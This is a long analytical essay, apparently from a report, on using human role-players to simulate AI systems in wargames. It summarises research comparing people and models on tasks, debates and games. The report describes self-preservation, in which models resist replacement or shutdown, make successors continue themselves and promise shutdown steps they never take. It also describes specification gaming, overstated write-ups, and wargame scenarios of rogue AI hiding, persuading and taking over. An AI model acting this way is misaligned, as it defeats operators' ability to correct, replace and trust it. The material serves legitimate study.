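A role-player who reads a new name on a card still knows who they are, but some models misidentify themselves unless they are told which model they are. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji asked several models which version of Claude they were. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash both answered Claude 2.0. Once told their true identity, models again showed a strong preference for themselves.

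In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Migliarini and colleagues asked models to judge the same software upgrade twice, once as the system in use and once as its possible replacement. *Existential Indifference* (2026) describes the test as detecting bias when a model invents switching costs to avoid being replaced, but dismisses the same costs when it is the possible replacement. According to Zhang and colleagues, the bias was strongest when the replacement was only slightly better.

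Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, changed what models believed about the other player in a game. In each of 20 rounds, two players received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pool, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. A player gets back only 0.8 for each point contributed, so a selfish player should contribute nothing. But if both players always make identical choices, each point a player contributes brings back 1.6, so even a selfish player should contribute everything.

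Long and Teplica told four models either that they were playing another AI agent or, falsely, that they were playing themselves. When both players were instructed to maximise their own points, the models contributed 2.0 to 3.3 points more per round with a supposed copy. When both were instructed to put the common good first, they contributed 0.4 to 2.8 points less with a supposed copy, which the reasoning about identical choices doesn't explain. In a second study, with reworded instructions and fewer reminders of who the opponent was, most differences shrank to less than a point and some reversed. What a model believes about itself can therefore affect its behaviour, but the effect may depend heavily on wording.

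Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested the candidates for AI identity most directly. They trained five open models to identify with one of five things: their weights, one running instance, their model family, their goal or their preferences. They trained each version on 1,200 short questions and answers. The weights version, for example, learned that "I" refers to its weights and that it ends when no copy of them exists. They removed anything that expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgment, so the training data never included an instruction to protect anything.

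The models nonetheless became more protective of whatever they had learned to identify with. Compared with the original models, those that identified with their weights were 45 percentage points more likely to reject a plan to replace them, and those that identified with one instance were 52 points more likely to reject a restart. The increase was 27 points for models that identified with the model family, 24 for those that identified with their preferences and 8 for those that identified with their goal. Resistance to losing other things fell more often than it rose, so the training had not made the models more protective in general.

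Hao and Ho then asked about copies. In two of the questions, the operator would shut the model down and give its work either to an identical system or to an unrelated one that was equally good at the job. The table shows average percentages across the five models.

| What the model identifies with | Says an identical copy is itself | Accepts handover to the copy | Accepts handover to an unrelated system | Approves an extra copy of itself |
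| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing added by training | Under 1 | 47 | 58 | 15 |
| Weights | 70 | 74 | 18 | 53 |
| Model family | 39 | 74 | 28 | 42 |
| Goal | 80 | 95 | 52 | 43 |
| Preferences | 83 | 84 | 13 | 45 |
| One instance | 0 | 11 | 5 | 24 |

The last row is probably closest to how a person would play the part. If you believe you are this one stream of experience, it won't console you that an identical twin is taking over your job. The models that identified with one instance accepted a handover to a copy only 11% of the time, while those that identified with their goal accepted it 95% of the time. These models differ almost only in what they learned to call "I", and a role-player following human instinct would represent only one of them well.

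Accepting one's own shutdown is not always the safer attitude. The models most willing to hand over to a copy were also much more likely than the original models to approve extra copies of themselves. When Hao and Ho let the models configure a more capable successor, the original models had it follow the operator 96% of the time. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences did this less than half the time, and in 43% to 48% of cases they made the successor a continuation of themselves. A role-player who worries about dying might never think of continuing through copies or a successor.

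These were all answers to multiple-choice scenarios, so they don't show what the models would do with real tools. One of the original models also declined to answer many of the questions about itself, which makes the baseline less certain. Hao and Ho describe related work by Douglas and colleagues, who used instructions instead of training to change models' idea of themselves, and argued that such a change can affect behaviour as much as a change of goals.

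### Too consistent and too attached

A lasting self limits the role-player, but it also adds a consistency that a chatbot may lack. Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a game in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it by asking up to 20 questions. A person picks an object at the start and sticks to it, while a chatbot may give answers that fit its earlier ones without having picked anything. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object. A model can avoid this by writing its choice in hidden reasoning, as long as the software keeps that reasoning.

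Suppose that in a tabletop exercise, the AI company plans to replace its AI in round four. The person playing the AI hears a rumour in round one and starts making allies, because the player will still be there in round four. A system that starts a new instance each round would do this only if earlier instances passed the plan on in notes, or if training led each instance to come up with a similar plan. Kulveit warns that our assumptions about human individuals can lead us to overestimate how coherent and goal-directed an AI is. The same assumptions can also make us underestimate how well separate instances might work towards the same end.

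Audiences may also see more planning in an AI's failures than there is. If the role-player promises to shut down the system and then doesn't, people will assume the promise was a lie. In 35% of the self-preservation cases that Zhang and colleagues recorded, the agent promised to take the required step and never took it. Some of these agents may have been hiding a plan, but Zhang and colleagues note that some apparent self-preservation comes from limited ability, such as ending a conversation too early.

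Players' concern for their reputation can have the opposite effect, because someone who betrays an ally in the game may have to eat lunch with them afterwards. A role-player may therefore make the AI too eager to survive but also too reluctant to do something nasty to survive.

People find it hard to act as if their own ending didn't matter. The programmers in Ought's relay handed their half-finished puzzles to strangers every ten minutes, but they then went on with their day. It is much harder to imagine handing over work and then not existing, without treating this as a loss. *Existential Indifference* argues that a superintelligence must be indifferent to its own ending to be safe. If developers manage to build such a system, its attitude to shutdown may be one of its hardest traits for a person to act.

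A player can easily say "go ahead, switch me off", but smaller decisions are harder. Suppose the mathematician playing the hospital's stock system discovers that she has been ordering the wrong dose of insulin for a week, and that reporting it will end the trial. She may delay because she is embarrassed, or report it at once because she wants the pharmacists to trust her next year. An indifferent system would have neither reason. Real AI agents resisted reporting their own faults more than almost any other request in Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, so the system might delay too. But if the staff learn from her that they can get the truth by asking tactfully, they may forget to check whether the system ever sent the report.

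## People and AI systems given the same task

The hospital could later give the mathematician and the finished stock system the same photographs and orders to find out how far she had misled its staff. Neither would be acting, so the results would show what each can do and tends to do. Researchers have made such comparisons using engineering problems, debates, a military crisis and simple games for money. Each result applies to particular models, some of which are now two or three years old.

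### Problems with an automatic score

In 2024, Wijk and colleagues released RE-Bench, a set of seven problems in machine-learning engineering, such as making a training program run faster. A computer scores every solution. They compared 61 human experts with AI agents built on the leading models of the time. With two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents, and with 32 hours, about twice as high.

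An agent could write and test a program several times while a person was still learning the problem, but the experts gained more from each extra hour. The 32-hour figure adds up the time spent on separate attempts and counts only the best result. For the humans, that means four experts working eight hours each. Part of their advantage may have come from variety, since four experts tend to get stuck on different things.

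Later studies also find that agents work much faster than people on tasks they can complete. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), agents took 88.3% less time than people, counting only the work tasks that both completed. In a pilot of *Buildrix* (2026), a building engineering test, agents averaged 78 points over eight tasks and engineers averaged 84. The agents matched or beat the engineer on three of the tasks.

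Agents can now also make use of much longer time budgets. In *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the AI company Prime Intellect gave 18 models the task of training a small language model to a set standard in as few steps as possible. The models had no internet access, and some ran for over a week. They started from a recipe that needs 3,290 steps, while the latest human record claim is 2,600. The table shows how much of that gap four models closed.

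| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by the best result | Days of agent time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 |

Fable 5 removed 280 steps on its first day and another 284 over the rest of the run, so the later days doubled the total, though each removed far fewer steps on average. These figures somewhat overstate the models' typical performance, because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs and continued the most promising one. The human record is also a demanding comparison, because it is the best claim on a public leaderboard. A single expert with nine days might well do worse than Fable 5.

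A short time limit can make an agent look much weaker than it is. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents write tasks that should be neither too easy nor too hard for another model. Kimi K3, one of the agents, scored 0.184 with a 45-minute limit and 0.541 with a three-hour limit. It could only find out how hard a task was by running the other model on a draft, which it then adjusted, so part of the extra time was spent waiting.

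Agents have outperformed people on some scored problems. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists experiments in which agents beat expert human performance, including one on using weaker models to train stronger ones. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible. Fable cut the record from 1.98 seconds to 1.828, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on it. Fable also exploited gaps in the rules, so people had to regrade its work to find the real gain.

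### Research without a score

Most research can't be scored automatically, and agents do much worse on this kind of work. Kirgis and colleagues gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, then asked researchers who had written the papers to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data has been given data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and chips for experiments.

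The agents needed no human help with the engineering, except for a bug in the surrounding software. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' own early ideas, but dropped the ambitious ones after small tests and never started over.

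They also managed their time and money badly. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents spent less than half of their $3,000. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it instead spent the whole sum in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. The researchers suspect that agents misjudge what they can do in an hour because they learned from human writing. An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, but it doesn't seem to recognise this. If so, the agents planned as if they worked at human speed, a mistake one would expect from a person playing the part of an AI.

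The study was small and its comparison was uneven. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on the same questions themselves, with far more computing power. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit.

Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked collaborators who work on AI to predict the outcome. Nine of the 11 who answered one question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve, but this did not happen. If asked to brief a role-player, these experts would probably have told the player to struggle with the engineering, which the agents did well.

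Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a similar test that ends with a score. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training method, then compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much it slowed training, and Fable 5's achieved none. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups overstated the results. GPT-6 Astra later did better, but it had probably learned about the human method in training.

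On problems where an agent can check its own progress, the crossover has probably moved from hours to days since 2024. None of these studies gave individual people and current agents the same series of budgets, so there is no new figure to compare with the eight hours of RE-Bench. In open-ended research, the length of the task may no longer be the main factor, because the agents had time and money left and found no use for them. Companies seem to divide the work accordingly. According to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026, agents run experiments and sometimes propose ideas, while people set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

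A person playing an AI researcher will therefore tend to perform worse than the AI on fast, scored tasks and show more judgment than it would on other work.

### Debaters

In Michael and colleagues' experiment, debate raised judges' accuracy by ten points over a single expert when the experts were human, and lowered it by two points when the expert was GPT-4. The samples are too small to show that debate works with people but not with models. There were 154 debates and 96 single-expert sessions with people, and 87 debates and 76 single-expert sessions with GPT-4. If the sessions were independent, the 12-point difference between these effects has a standard error of about eight points, so chance could easily have produced it.

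Dishonest people fooled the judge three times as often as GPT-4 did, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could tell when GPT-4 was lying because it lied clumsily, but were left unsure when it was honest. GPT-4 also wasted space in debates, where 35% of the text it quoted from the stories repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people.

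From these results, with people standing in for a better AI, Michael and colleagues predicted that as AI became more skilled, a single expert would mislead judges more and debate would help them more. Experiments with models, beginning a year later, have mostly supported this prediction. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger models acting as a single expert, and so became less accurate. Carro and colleagues' review of the field reports that making debaters more persuasive improved judges' results.

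Debates between current models also help judges, while GPT-4's debates did not. Carro and colleagues' human judges became about 16 points more accurate after debates between instances of Claude Opus 4.5. When the model acted as a single expert, their accuracy barely changed, going from 51% to 49%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that judges did better with AI debate than with a single AI expert.

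These studies used different questions from the New York experiment rather than repeating it with a newer model. The judge in New York did not have the text, while the judge in Carro and colleagues' debates lacked expertise. This difference matters because debate helps most reliably when the debaters have read something the judge has not. Without that advantage, according to Carro and colleagues' review, debate doesn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

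### Judges

Carro and colleagues also used models as judges. After reading debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. In most settings, debate did not help model judges as it had helped people. One reason may be that these two models started at about 85%, which left them less room to improve and more room to get worse than people who started at 41%.

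Human and model judges differed more clearly in groups. When people voted and more confident votes counted for more, the group's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. No way of combining model judges improved their accuracy significantly, even when Carro and colleagues added more of them, as one would expect if models tend to make the same mistakes. When similar judges discussed a case, those in a correct minority changed their answer more often than those in a mistaken minority. In more varied panels, those in a mistaken minority changed their answer more often.

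An experimenter who tests a panel of judges with five people, and then builds it from five instances of the same model, may lose most of the benefit of using a panel.

### Advisers in a crisis

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared people and models in a war game. The 214 national security experts formed 48 teams, each advising the US President on a standoff between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, the teams set rules for firing, including rules for a new AI weapon. In the second, they had to respond to China's reaction after the weapon misfired and killed Chinese crew members. The teams had 21 possible actions over the two moves.

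GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each played 80 games. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. All three models were more likely than people to hold fire unless fired upon, and to increase weapons production after the misfire. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon choose targets. The number of matching actions doesn't show how much each difference matters, since firing on a ship and ordering more intelligence each count as one action.

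After a de-escalatory first move, human teams were also less likely than the models to choose aggressive actions in the second. The rate was 65% for human teams, 73% for GPT-4 and about 85% for the other two models.

However, Lamparth and colleagues told each model to simulate a team of people as accurately as possible, rather than asking for its own advice. The model wrote the whole team's discussion. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can play people, the reverse of the role-play this report covers. A model that did this badly might still give good advice of its own.

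The simulated advisers were strangely polite. They made short statements and hardly ever disagreed, even when instructed to. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or every member as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to the team's choices. But when the models wrote more dialogue before choosing, they chose more actions and more aggressive ones.

GPT-4o, the newest of the three models, dates from 2024. Lamparth and colleagues expected better models to write less farcical discussions, so an organiser should not use these results to predict how a 2026 model would behave in a crisis.

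### Asking for one shekel less

The 11–20 game is simple enough to show where people and models differ. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 extra. Asking for 20 guarantees 20 shekels. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19 and collect 39. A player who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. The number a player picks gives a rough idea of how many steps ahead they have thought.

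In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Lee and colleagues (2024) had eight models play the game 1,000 times each between February and April 2024, with a new session every time. They compared the results with those of 108 people from the 2012 experiment that introduced the game. People typically asked for 17, three steps down from 20, while most of the models asked for 19 or 20. GPT-3.5 was the main exception, with requests spread over the whole range.

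Asking for less isn't always the better strategy, though. If both players choose at random from a stable mix of requests, every request in the mix earns the same on average. Asking for 20 always earns 20. Asking for 19 earns 19, plus a bonus of 20 if the other player asks for 20, so the two requests earn the same only if the chance of that bonus is 5%. The same calculation gives a 10% chance that the other player asks for 19, 15% for 18, 20% for 17 and 25% for 16, which leaves 25% for 15. Against such an opponent, a player who always asks for 20 earns as much on average as one who asks for 17. Against the models of 2024, a person who asked for 17 would usually have got no bonus.

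An instance has a special reason to ask for 20, the safe amount. If it is sure that the other player thinks exactly as it does, it should expect both to make the same request, and identical requests never earn the bonus. But the instructions mentioned only another player, and nothing suggests that the models reasoned this way. Gao and colleagues found that some of the larger models seemed to misunderstand the rules, and that the reasons models gave did not always match what they did.

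To test whether a model can think further ahead when it has a reason to, researchers can tell it how deeply its opponent reasons. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) does this with variants of the game and more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

In another game that tests the same kind of thinking, leading models have reasoned more steps ahead than people. In a beauty contest, every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. Starting from a naive guess of 50, one step of reasoning gives 33, two give 22 and three give 15. People guess about 37 on average. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which leading models guessed about 18. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents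 in strategic games* (2025), two older models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, both guessed 50 in a three-player version.

The beauty contest was probably in the models' training data. When Gao and colleagues asked the models to recite the instructions for several games, they were generally perfect on the classic games but could not produce the instructions for the 11–20 game. A model trained on many discussions of the beauty contest can give a sophisticated answer without working it out. Someone playing an AI in both games would have to reason further than most people in the beauty contest and less far than most people in the 11–20 game.

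### Playing the same game ten times

In repeated games, players can learn about one another. Teo used a version of the common-pool game that Long and Teplica gave to models. It had four players, 20 tokens a round and a return of only 0.4 to the giver for each token contributed. People usually start by giving about half, then give less as they see others holding back.

Teo tested models of six sizes from Qwen 2.5, a family released in 2024. At every size, the models' contributions stayed flat or rose over ten rounds. They gave more when the game had no fixed end, but they didn't stop giving in the last round, when there was nothing left to gain from encouraging others. Teo concludes that the models recognise what kind of game they are in and keep to one level of reasoning. In a benchmark of 25 models that Teo cites, however, models did turn selfish in the last round. Giving until the end may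 therefore be specific to this model family rather than common to AI systems in general.

### Which differences come from being an AI?

Some of these differences should remain however a developer trains a model, because they come from running fast, in copies and with resets. Others could disappear with the next version or a reworded instruction. Changing one thing at a time can help tell them apart. If giving people and models different time limits makes them more alike, speed is a likely cause. If a new prompt alone makes them more alike, the model's situation cannot be the only cause.

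| Difference | Most likely source | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents lead on short, scored tasks | Speed | In 2024, the lead vanished when both sides had more time |
| Agents break rules they acknowledged days earlier | Memory | The software condenses the context as a project goes on |
| More model judges add little | Copies and related models | Their mistakes overlap more than people's |
| Agents rarely start a failing project afresh | Skills | They had the time, money and tools to do so |
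| Simulated advisers never argue | Prompting and training | One model wrote every part |
| Models go further in famous games | Training | They could recite the rules of those games |

All 1,000 sessions of the 11–20 game used the same weights, but copying alone doesn't explain their narrow range of choices. Gao and colleagues made GPT-4o match the human spread by training it further on the original human choices, even though it still ran as identical instances with no memory of earlier sessions. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) extends this idea with profiles learned from 1,670 human choices in many versions of the game. The language of the prompt also mattered, as GPT-4's choices reflected fewer steps of reasoning in Chinese than in English under the same rules.

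GPT-4's bad lies are harder to classify. It may have lacked the skill to lie well, or training may have made it reluctant to deceive, a possibility Michael and colleagues raise. The distinction matters for safety because a developer could remove the reluctance much more easily than a bad actor could supply the missing skill. A role-player who lies well would misrepresent GPT-4 in both cases, but might represent a version without the honesty training fairly accurately only if reluctance caused the bad lies.

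The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' projects probably left days unused for two reasons. They worked fast enough to have time to spare, and training may have led them to judge how long a paper takes by human standards. Days went unused even though the agents could check the clock and had been encouraged to use their remaining budget. On another test, people had to tell GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early.

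None of the differences can be confidently traced to the lack of a lasting self. The experiments gave players little to lose, and hardly any of them varied what a player could gain or keep. The New York debates come closest to showing such a link. The students competed on leaderboards for seven months and could find out after each session whom they had beaten, while GPT-4 had no ranking to defend from one debate to the next. Some of the students' skill at deception may have come from caring about their ranking, but nobody tested this by running the debates without leaderboards.

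## Ways to narrow the gaps, and what each leaves

Organisers can narrow most of the gaps between a role-player and an AI, but nearly every remedy leaves part of the gap or creates a new one. This is easiest to see in tabletop exercises, where the AI is often far more capable than any existing system and the person playing it has half an hour per move.

### The AI player's seat

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 forecast, runs the exercise Adler played in. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* describes how people take roles such as the US President, China or the head of a leading AI company, and go through a scenario like the forecast's. At Adler's table, one person represented the entire AI safety community.

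In some games, dice set the AI's values. Adler's dice produced an AI that put its own preservation first. In a run from late 2024, described in *AI 92 Behind the Curve*, the dice produced an AI with something close to true morality. The game ended well only because of that roll, since the pause the players had agreed on was too loose to have worked. Jan Kulveit, who compared AI systems to a grove of aspens, played the AIs in that run, which the same account describes as the most challenging role. In another run, a single player controlled AIs whose operators had given them different instructions, and these AIs often came into conflict.

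In 2026, a game designer tested The Endgame, a game for about 40 people, and concluded that its hardest question was how to model the AI at all. Three people played a team called "The AI", and some testers weren't sure whether the team was a superintelligence or a group of humans misusing one.

Many games avoid the problem by having no AI player. Intelligence Rising typically has four teams, which play governments and technology companies, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that the research organisation has run hundreds of simulations about advanced AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one of these simulations, in which participants played senior officials advising the US President.

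In RAND's game, officials learn of a cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, they learn that rogue AI agents carried it out and are spreading through computer systems worldwide. RAND wrote the AI's actions beforehand, so nobody had to think like an AI under time pressure. But a scripted AI can't change its plans when the officials change theirs. This one also never communicated with them, and participants said they needed to understand a rogue AI's motives better. A script may be enough for studying how officials handle a crisis, but it can't show how an AI would respond if they cornered it.

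Some evidence also suggests that acting out a conflict helps people predict it. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) cites experiments in which experts and novices were very bad at forecasting decisions in conflicts when they only imagined themselves in another person's position. Groups that took the roles and interacted predicted the real decisions much more accurately. But the participants were playing other people, so the advantage may not extend to someone playing an AI.

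### Half an hour for three months

If one of Adler's 30-minute rounds stood for three months, or 13 weeks, an instance running day and night would have 2,184 hours to think. The table uses the earlier speeds of 150 words a minute for speech and 65 tokens a second for a leading model.

| Thinker | Time | Words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person, at the speed of speech | 30 minutes | 4,500 |
| Person, at Korba's estimate for inner speech | 30 minutes | 120,000 |
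| One instance | 30 minutes | 88,000 |
| One instance | 3 months | 383 million |

The instance produces about 85,000 times as many words as the person does at the speed of speech. A factor of about 20 comes from how fast the instance writes, and the other factor, almost 4,400, comes from squeezing three months into half an hour. Because the time compression accounts for most of the gap, Korba's much higher estimate of human speed still leaves a ratio of about 3,200.

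However, the President's player also has only half an hour to cover three months. A President who works 60 hours a week would have 780 hours, enough for 7 million words at the speed of speech. One instance of the AI would get through about 55 times as many, an advantage the game leaves out by giving both players equal time. That factor of 55 matters more for predicting who outwits whom than the factor of 85,000 between the AI and its player.

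To restore that ratio, the organiser could give the AI player 27 hours per round, or cut the President's turn to 33 seconds. A more practical version might give the AI player eight hours. That is 16 times as long as the President gets, but the full ratio would require about 3.4 times as many hours. Four such rounds would still take four working days, and organisers already struggle to find enough time. Intelligence Rising takes four to five hours, or about three in an abbreviated version. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of its creators, told Axios that attempts to make a shorter version hadn't worked.

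It would be simpler to send the AI player the scenario a week early. The player could then arrive with several plans and replies to the obvious objections, but couldn't prepare for an alliance that two other players form in round two.

Extra time lets a person check more possibilities, but it doesn't give them ideas beyond their ability. It could also add to any advantage the person has over the AI they are playing. Someone with a free evening may spend part of it working out what would flatter the President, which people may do better than the AI.

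The factor of 55 also assumes that the AI can use all of its 2,184 hours, but a plan like the secret chip factory consists mostly of waiting. A single time allowance for the whole game will therefore be too large for some plans and too small for others. The facilitator could instead give extra time only for moves that consist mostly of thinking, such as searching for flaws in software.

### More people for more copies

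The usual way to represent many copies is to put more people on the AI's side. *The Treacherous Turn is finished* introduces a tabletop game in which the whole group plays one misaligned AI and the game master controls the humans who oppose it. But one game master then has to think for every government and company trying to stop the AI, which may make humanity too easy to beat.

Someone interested in a larger game suggested letting an online audience play the AI, since together they would have more bandwidth than the players in the room. A thousand people would contribute 500 hours of thought per half-hour round. At the speed of speech, that is 4.5 million words, or about 1% of what one instance would write in three months. Someone would also have to turn the suggestions into a single move, and a person could read only about one word in 600 in half an hour. The audience could vote, but the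 most popular plan might not be good, and so many people couldn't keep it secret for long.

A crowd also varies more than copies of one model do. The organiser can reduce this extra variety by having one person write the plan and giving the crowd only the work that the copies would divide among themselves, such as checking 500 files.

Another approach is to have one player represent groups of copies. After the run with the conflicting AIs, someone objected that the real world would contain thousands or millions of AIs with separate goals, not a handful. The reply was that most would hardly matter. The AIs in OpenAI's data centres all had essentially the same instructions, and made up 20% of the AI population at first and slightly more than half at one point. The five largest groups controlled roughly 90% of the computing power, money and access to powerful people. On those assumptions, one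 to four AI factions are a reasonable approximation.

Having one player run two factions takes fewer people, but that player knows the secrets of both, so neither faction can really bluff the other in a negotiation. Using two players solves that problem, though they will probably differ from each other more than two instances of the same AI with different instructions would.

### A new player every round

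If the AI starts each round without memories of earlier ones, the organiser can replace the person playing it after each round. The next player waits outside until then and comes in with only the notes that the AI would have. When the President mentions a promise from round one, the new player really doesn't know whether the AI made it.

Reading the notes takes up part of each turn, as in Ought's relay. The organiser can hand over most of the notes during the previous round, as long as the players are still in separate rooms.

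This needs many people. The early, unstructured games that Avin and colleagues ran typically had four to eight turns, so each would have needed four to eight AI players. The players would also differ in skill. If a charming player hands over to a blunt one, the President may decide that the AI has become hostile, when only the player has changed. The organiser could vary the order of the players from game to game so that the charming player doesn't always go first.

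Repeating the whole game with new participants shows how much depended on who played. Smith and colleagues did this with their four runs, making small changes to the scenario along the way. But four games are very few. An AI player's plan with an even chance of working will fail in all four about 6% of the time. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) drew on 43 games of Intelligence Rising over four years. Even if a plan failed in all 43, its chance of success could still be as high as about 7%. This calculation assumes that the games are independent, and they are not if the same facilitator decides every time that the plan wouldn't work.

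### Looking things up

A searchable transcript lets the AI player quote exactly what the President said two hours ago. *The Treacherous Turn* comes with a web tool for a similar purpose. Players use it to record the AI's abilities and upgrades, keep notes on their schemes, and track computations that take a long time in the game, and they all see the same record. The game master's side tracks game time and background events, and does the arithmetic.

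The player may need half a minute to find the right passage in the transcript while the conversation moves on. An assistant can search for it, but the player then has to read and listen at the same time. If the AI is supposed to forget between rounds, the full transcript also gives the player more than the AI would have, so the organiser should provide only the text that would be in the AI's context window.

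A language model could be a faster assistant. In half an hour, one instance could write 88,000 words of summaries and suggestions, but the player could read less than a tenth of that, even if they ignored everyone else. Using a model also makes the performance harder to interpret. If the player adopts its plan for blackmailing a minister, the plan's weaknesses may come from the model, but the player still judged it worth using.

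### Mistakes chosen by software

Because people can't fail at a fixed random rate, software should introduce the AI's mistakes. Suppose the AI in a military exercise counts missile launchers in 40 satellite photographs and gets 5% of the counts wrong. Whenever the player gives a count, the software could change it with a probability of 5%.

That gets the rate of errors right, but not their pattern. A model that miscounts a photograph will often miscount it again, whereas rolling again each time would usually give the right count. The software should therefore choose the misread photographs once, before the game. It can also give the player the wrong count instead of the photograph, so that the player believes there are 22 launchers and doesn't have to pretend not to know the right number.

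On average two photographs would be wrong, but about one game in eight would have no mistakes. An organiser who wants to see how the generals cope with a mistake may prefer to include exactly two every time, though the game would then no longer show how often mistakes happen.

The player may still become suspicious if another report mentions 23 launchers, though the AI might not. The organiser also needs to know what sort of mistakes the AI makes. Running a current model on the photographs would show which ones it misreads, but the organiser would have to guess the error rate that the software applies for a model from 2029.

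### What to put on the role card

Instructions about what the AI wants can partly replace the player's own motives. In the run with the conflicting AIs, one goal of the AIs was to follow their specification, and the players used OpenAI's published one as a reference. As far as the AIs wanted to follow it, they put principles such as human rights first and the operator's instructions second. When a power struggle broke out at an American AI company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write those instructions. A player relying on human instinct might instead have asked who deserved to win.

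But people aren't very good at setting aside their own perspectives, even when playing a role they know well. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that even US citizens had trouble switching quickly between playing a president of one party and a president of the other. After a wargame about AI and animal welfare with 19 leaders of the animal movement, Sentient Futures' *AGI animals wargame* warned that the game was only as good as the participants' ability to model their characters' perspectives. The organisers had assigned roles by expertise, but nobody has experience of being a superintelligence.

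Limits on what the AI player knows work better if the organiser enforces them. The jury experiments suggest that people only partly succeed when they try to ignore something they know, so it is safer to withhold the information from the player. The player can sit in another room and receive only the messages that the AI would receive, which also stops them from reading faces or interrupting.

The separate room may be the wrong remedy for a very capable AI, though. One lesson from the run with the conflicting AIs was that, past a certain level of ability, everyone who matters strategically must have AI advisers "in their ear". Such an AI could hear far more than anyone at the table, but its player, alone in another room, would hear the least. The organiser could give the player a live feed of every conversation, but nobody can follow six conversations at once.

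Organisers can also promise the AI player a new role after a shutdown, so that the player has no reason to fear having nothing to do. In the 2024 run, one player played Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, until Altman lost a power struggle on a die roll. The player then continued as Elon Musk.

Players may also want to win. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) describes a tendency to "play the game" instead of the problem. For example, some players gamble everything on the last turn because they won't have to live with the consequences. Keeping the number of rounds secret helps, but players probably still know when the session is due to end.

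### Abilities that nobody can act out

A facilitator can give the AI abilities that its player lacks. For example, the player announces that the AI will search a bank's software for flaws, and the facilitator decides whether 10,000 copies working for three months would find one. This takes seconds and can make up for missing speed, copies and intelligence at once, but the outcome then depends on the facilitator's beliefs about AI.

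*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes an exercise in Washington, based on AI 2027, with well-known AI thinkers and current or former government officials. The AI openly went rogue, and the players shut down AI internationally by unplugging all the servers. They still lost, because the shutdown took a few months and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The group largely agreed that the AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else through social engineering, hacking or "something we'd never even think of".

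That judgment may be right, since a superintelligence would presumably have ideas that the people in the room did not. But nobody had to name the last method, so nobody could point out why it would fail. The group's agreement shows what informed people expected of such an AI, but it adds little evidence that they were correct.

Persuasion has the same difficulty. In the run with the conflicting AIs, an AI could in effect take over the world by persuasion early in the game, before it was superhuman at persuading. One participant was not sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the exercises. *AI 92 Behind the Curve* also reports that when abilities such as superhuman persuasion appeared had a big effect on how the game went. A facilitator who introduces this ability in round two may get a very different ending from one who waits until round five.

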